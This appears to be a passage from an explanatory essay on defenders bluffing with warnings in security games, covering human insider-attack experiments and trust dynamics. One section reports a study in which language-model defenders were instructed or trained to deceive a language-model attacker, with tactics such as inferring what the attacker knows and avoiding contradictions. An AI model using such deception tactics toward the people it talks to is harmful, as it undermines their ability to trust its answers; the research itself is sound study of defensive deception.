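If every warned attacker withdraws, reducing *f* from 1 to 0.75 raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.3, because the defender gives up a quarter of its successful bluffs. But if 70% of warned attackers go ahead under the full scheme, the loss is 0.48. Leaving out a quarter of the warnings then reduces the loss if it brings the share who go ahead below 60%.

Cooney and colleagues think people become desensitised to warnings they see too often. In the second round, their decision tree predicted attacks after 83% of warnings at computers that gave warnings at least 77% of the time, and after 71% at computers that gave them between 62% and 77% of the time. These groups also differed in coverage, payoffs and bluff rates, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. The comparison between the full and three-quarters schemes is less confounded because both had the same share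 of bluffs.

Too few warnings are also a problem, since participants nearly always attacked without one. The schemes based on models of compliance therefore did best by varying how often they gave warnings. They kept most warnings at computers with modest rewards and low penalties, and left out up to about half at tempting but risky ones. The neural-network scheme also gave fewer warnings than the full scheme in the first three rounds and equally many in the fourth, when participants had become more compliant. It did significantly better than the full scheme in that last round, which suggests that giving fewer warnings earlier had helped.

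None of the reduced-frequency schemes lowered the share of warnings that were bluffs. The experiment therefore does not show whether a defender would do better by giving attackers a clear reason to comply. Participants knew the chance that each warning was false, which real attackers would have to estimate.

A defender could also adapt its warnings to each attacker. Edward Cranford and colleagues, who devised the insider-attack scenario, have proposed personalised signals based on cognitive models, which simulate how a person makes decisions. The defender might warn less often when the model indicates that an attacker has begun to ignore warnings. It would need to recognise the same attacker from one encounter to the next, which is easier on a company network than on a motorway. An attacker who understood the method could also ignore warnings on purpose to influence the model, just as attackers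 can mislead a defender who learns their payoffs.

### Language-model attackers

Software attackers may keep an explicit trust score. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had a language model play an attacker who questions a defender, also a language model, about details such as an employee's department and team. The defender tries to make the attacker leave with a wrong answer. The attacker's trust score starts at 5. It has instructions to lower the score after evasions, contradictions or answers that conflict with what it already knows, and to raise it after correct answers to test questions. If the score reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender fails.

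The table shows how often defenders fooled the attacker, both in all conversations and in the roughly two thirds where the attacker already knew part of the answer.

| Defender | All conversations | Attacker knew part of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to give wrong answers | 37.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4, told to consider the attacker's beliefs | 51.1% | 26.7% |
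| Gemini 3 Pro, told to consider the attacker's beliefs | 57.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to fool attackers and infer what they know | 51.3% | 42.4% |

Simple lies fooled nearly every attacker who knew nothing beforehand but almost none who could check them. The trained defender did better against informed attackers partly because it learned to ask questions first and avoid contradicting what they knew. Attackers who pretended to know more than they did were harder to fool, and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate against partly informed attackers who did this fell to 20.8%.

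The study shows how quickly a defender can lose an attacker's trust when the attacker has independent knowledge to check the defender's claims against. It does not establish how an AI agent would respond to repeated warnings if left to judge for itself, since the attackers lowered their trust because Xiao and colleagues told them to, and the study involved lies in conversation, not warnings about guards. The models are also no longer the strongest available, so the success rates are out of date.

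### Whether bluffing uses up trust

Each bluff makes the next warning less believable if attackers trust the defender because they think it never bluffs, but this effect is much weaker if they know the defender's scheme. An attacker who expects half of all warnings to be false learns nothing new from one more false warning. Trust suffers only if the defender bluffs more often than it has said it will.

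The insider-attack game gives this reply some support. Participants complied more as the game went on, even though many of the warnings they saw were false. The evidence is not conclusive, because the rounds came in a fixed order and used different computers, which may explain part of the change. Results from the scheme with an adjusted bluff rate support a weaker version of the objection, since it gave more warnings than the full scheme and participants attacked more under it.

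How much trust a bluff uses up also depends on whether anyone discovers it. An attacker who withdraws after a warning usually never learns whether the target was guarded. When the defender gives no warning at an unguarded target, the attack always succeeds, and attackers may count this as evidence of the defender's honesty. For a defender who bluffs at two thirds of unguarded targets and is honest at the rest, Arcaklioglu and Eksin's score settles at 0.33 if attackers ignore and expose every bluff, 0.5 if they expose half, and 0.83 if they expose a tenth.

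This kind of trust can therefore sustain itself, because compliant attackers expose few bluffs and the score stays high. Distrust can also sustain itself, because attackers who test most warnings find many of them false. A defender whom attackers initially distrust may then have to bluff less for a time, even if they would tolerate the full bluff rate once they trusted the defender. However, the advantage of a high score disappears if attackers allow for undiscovered bluffs, or if some deliberately test warnings and tell the others what they find.
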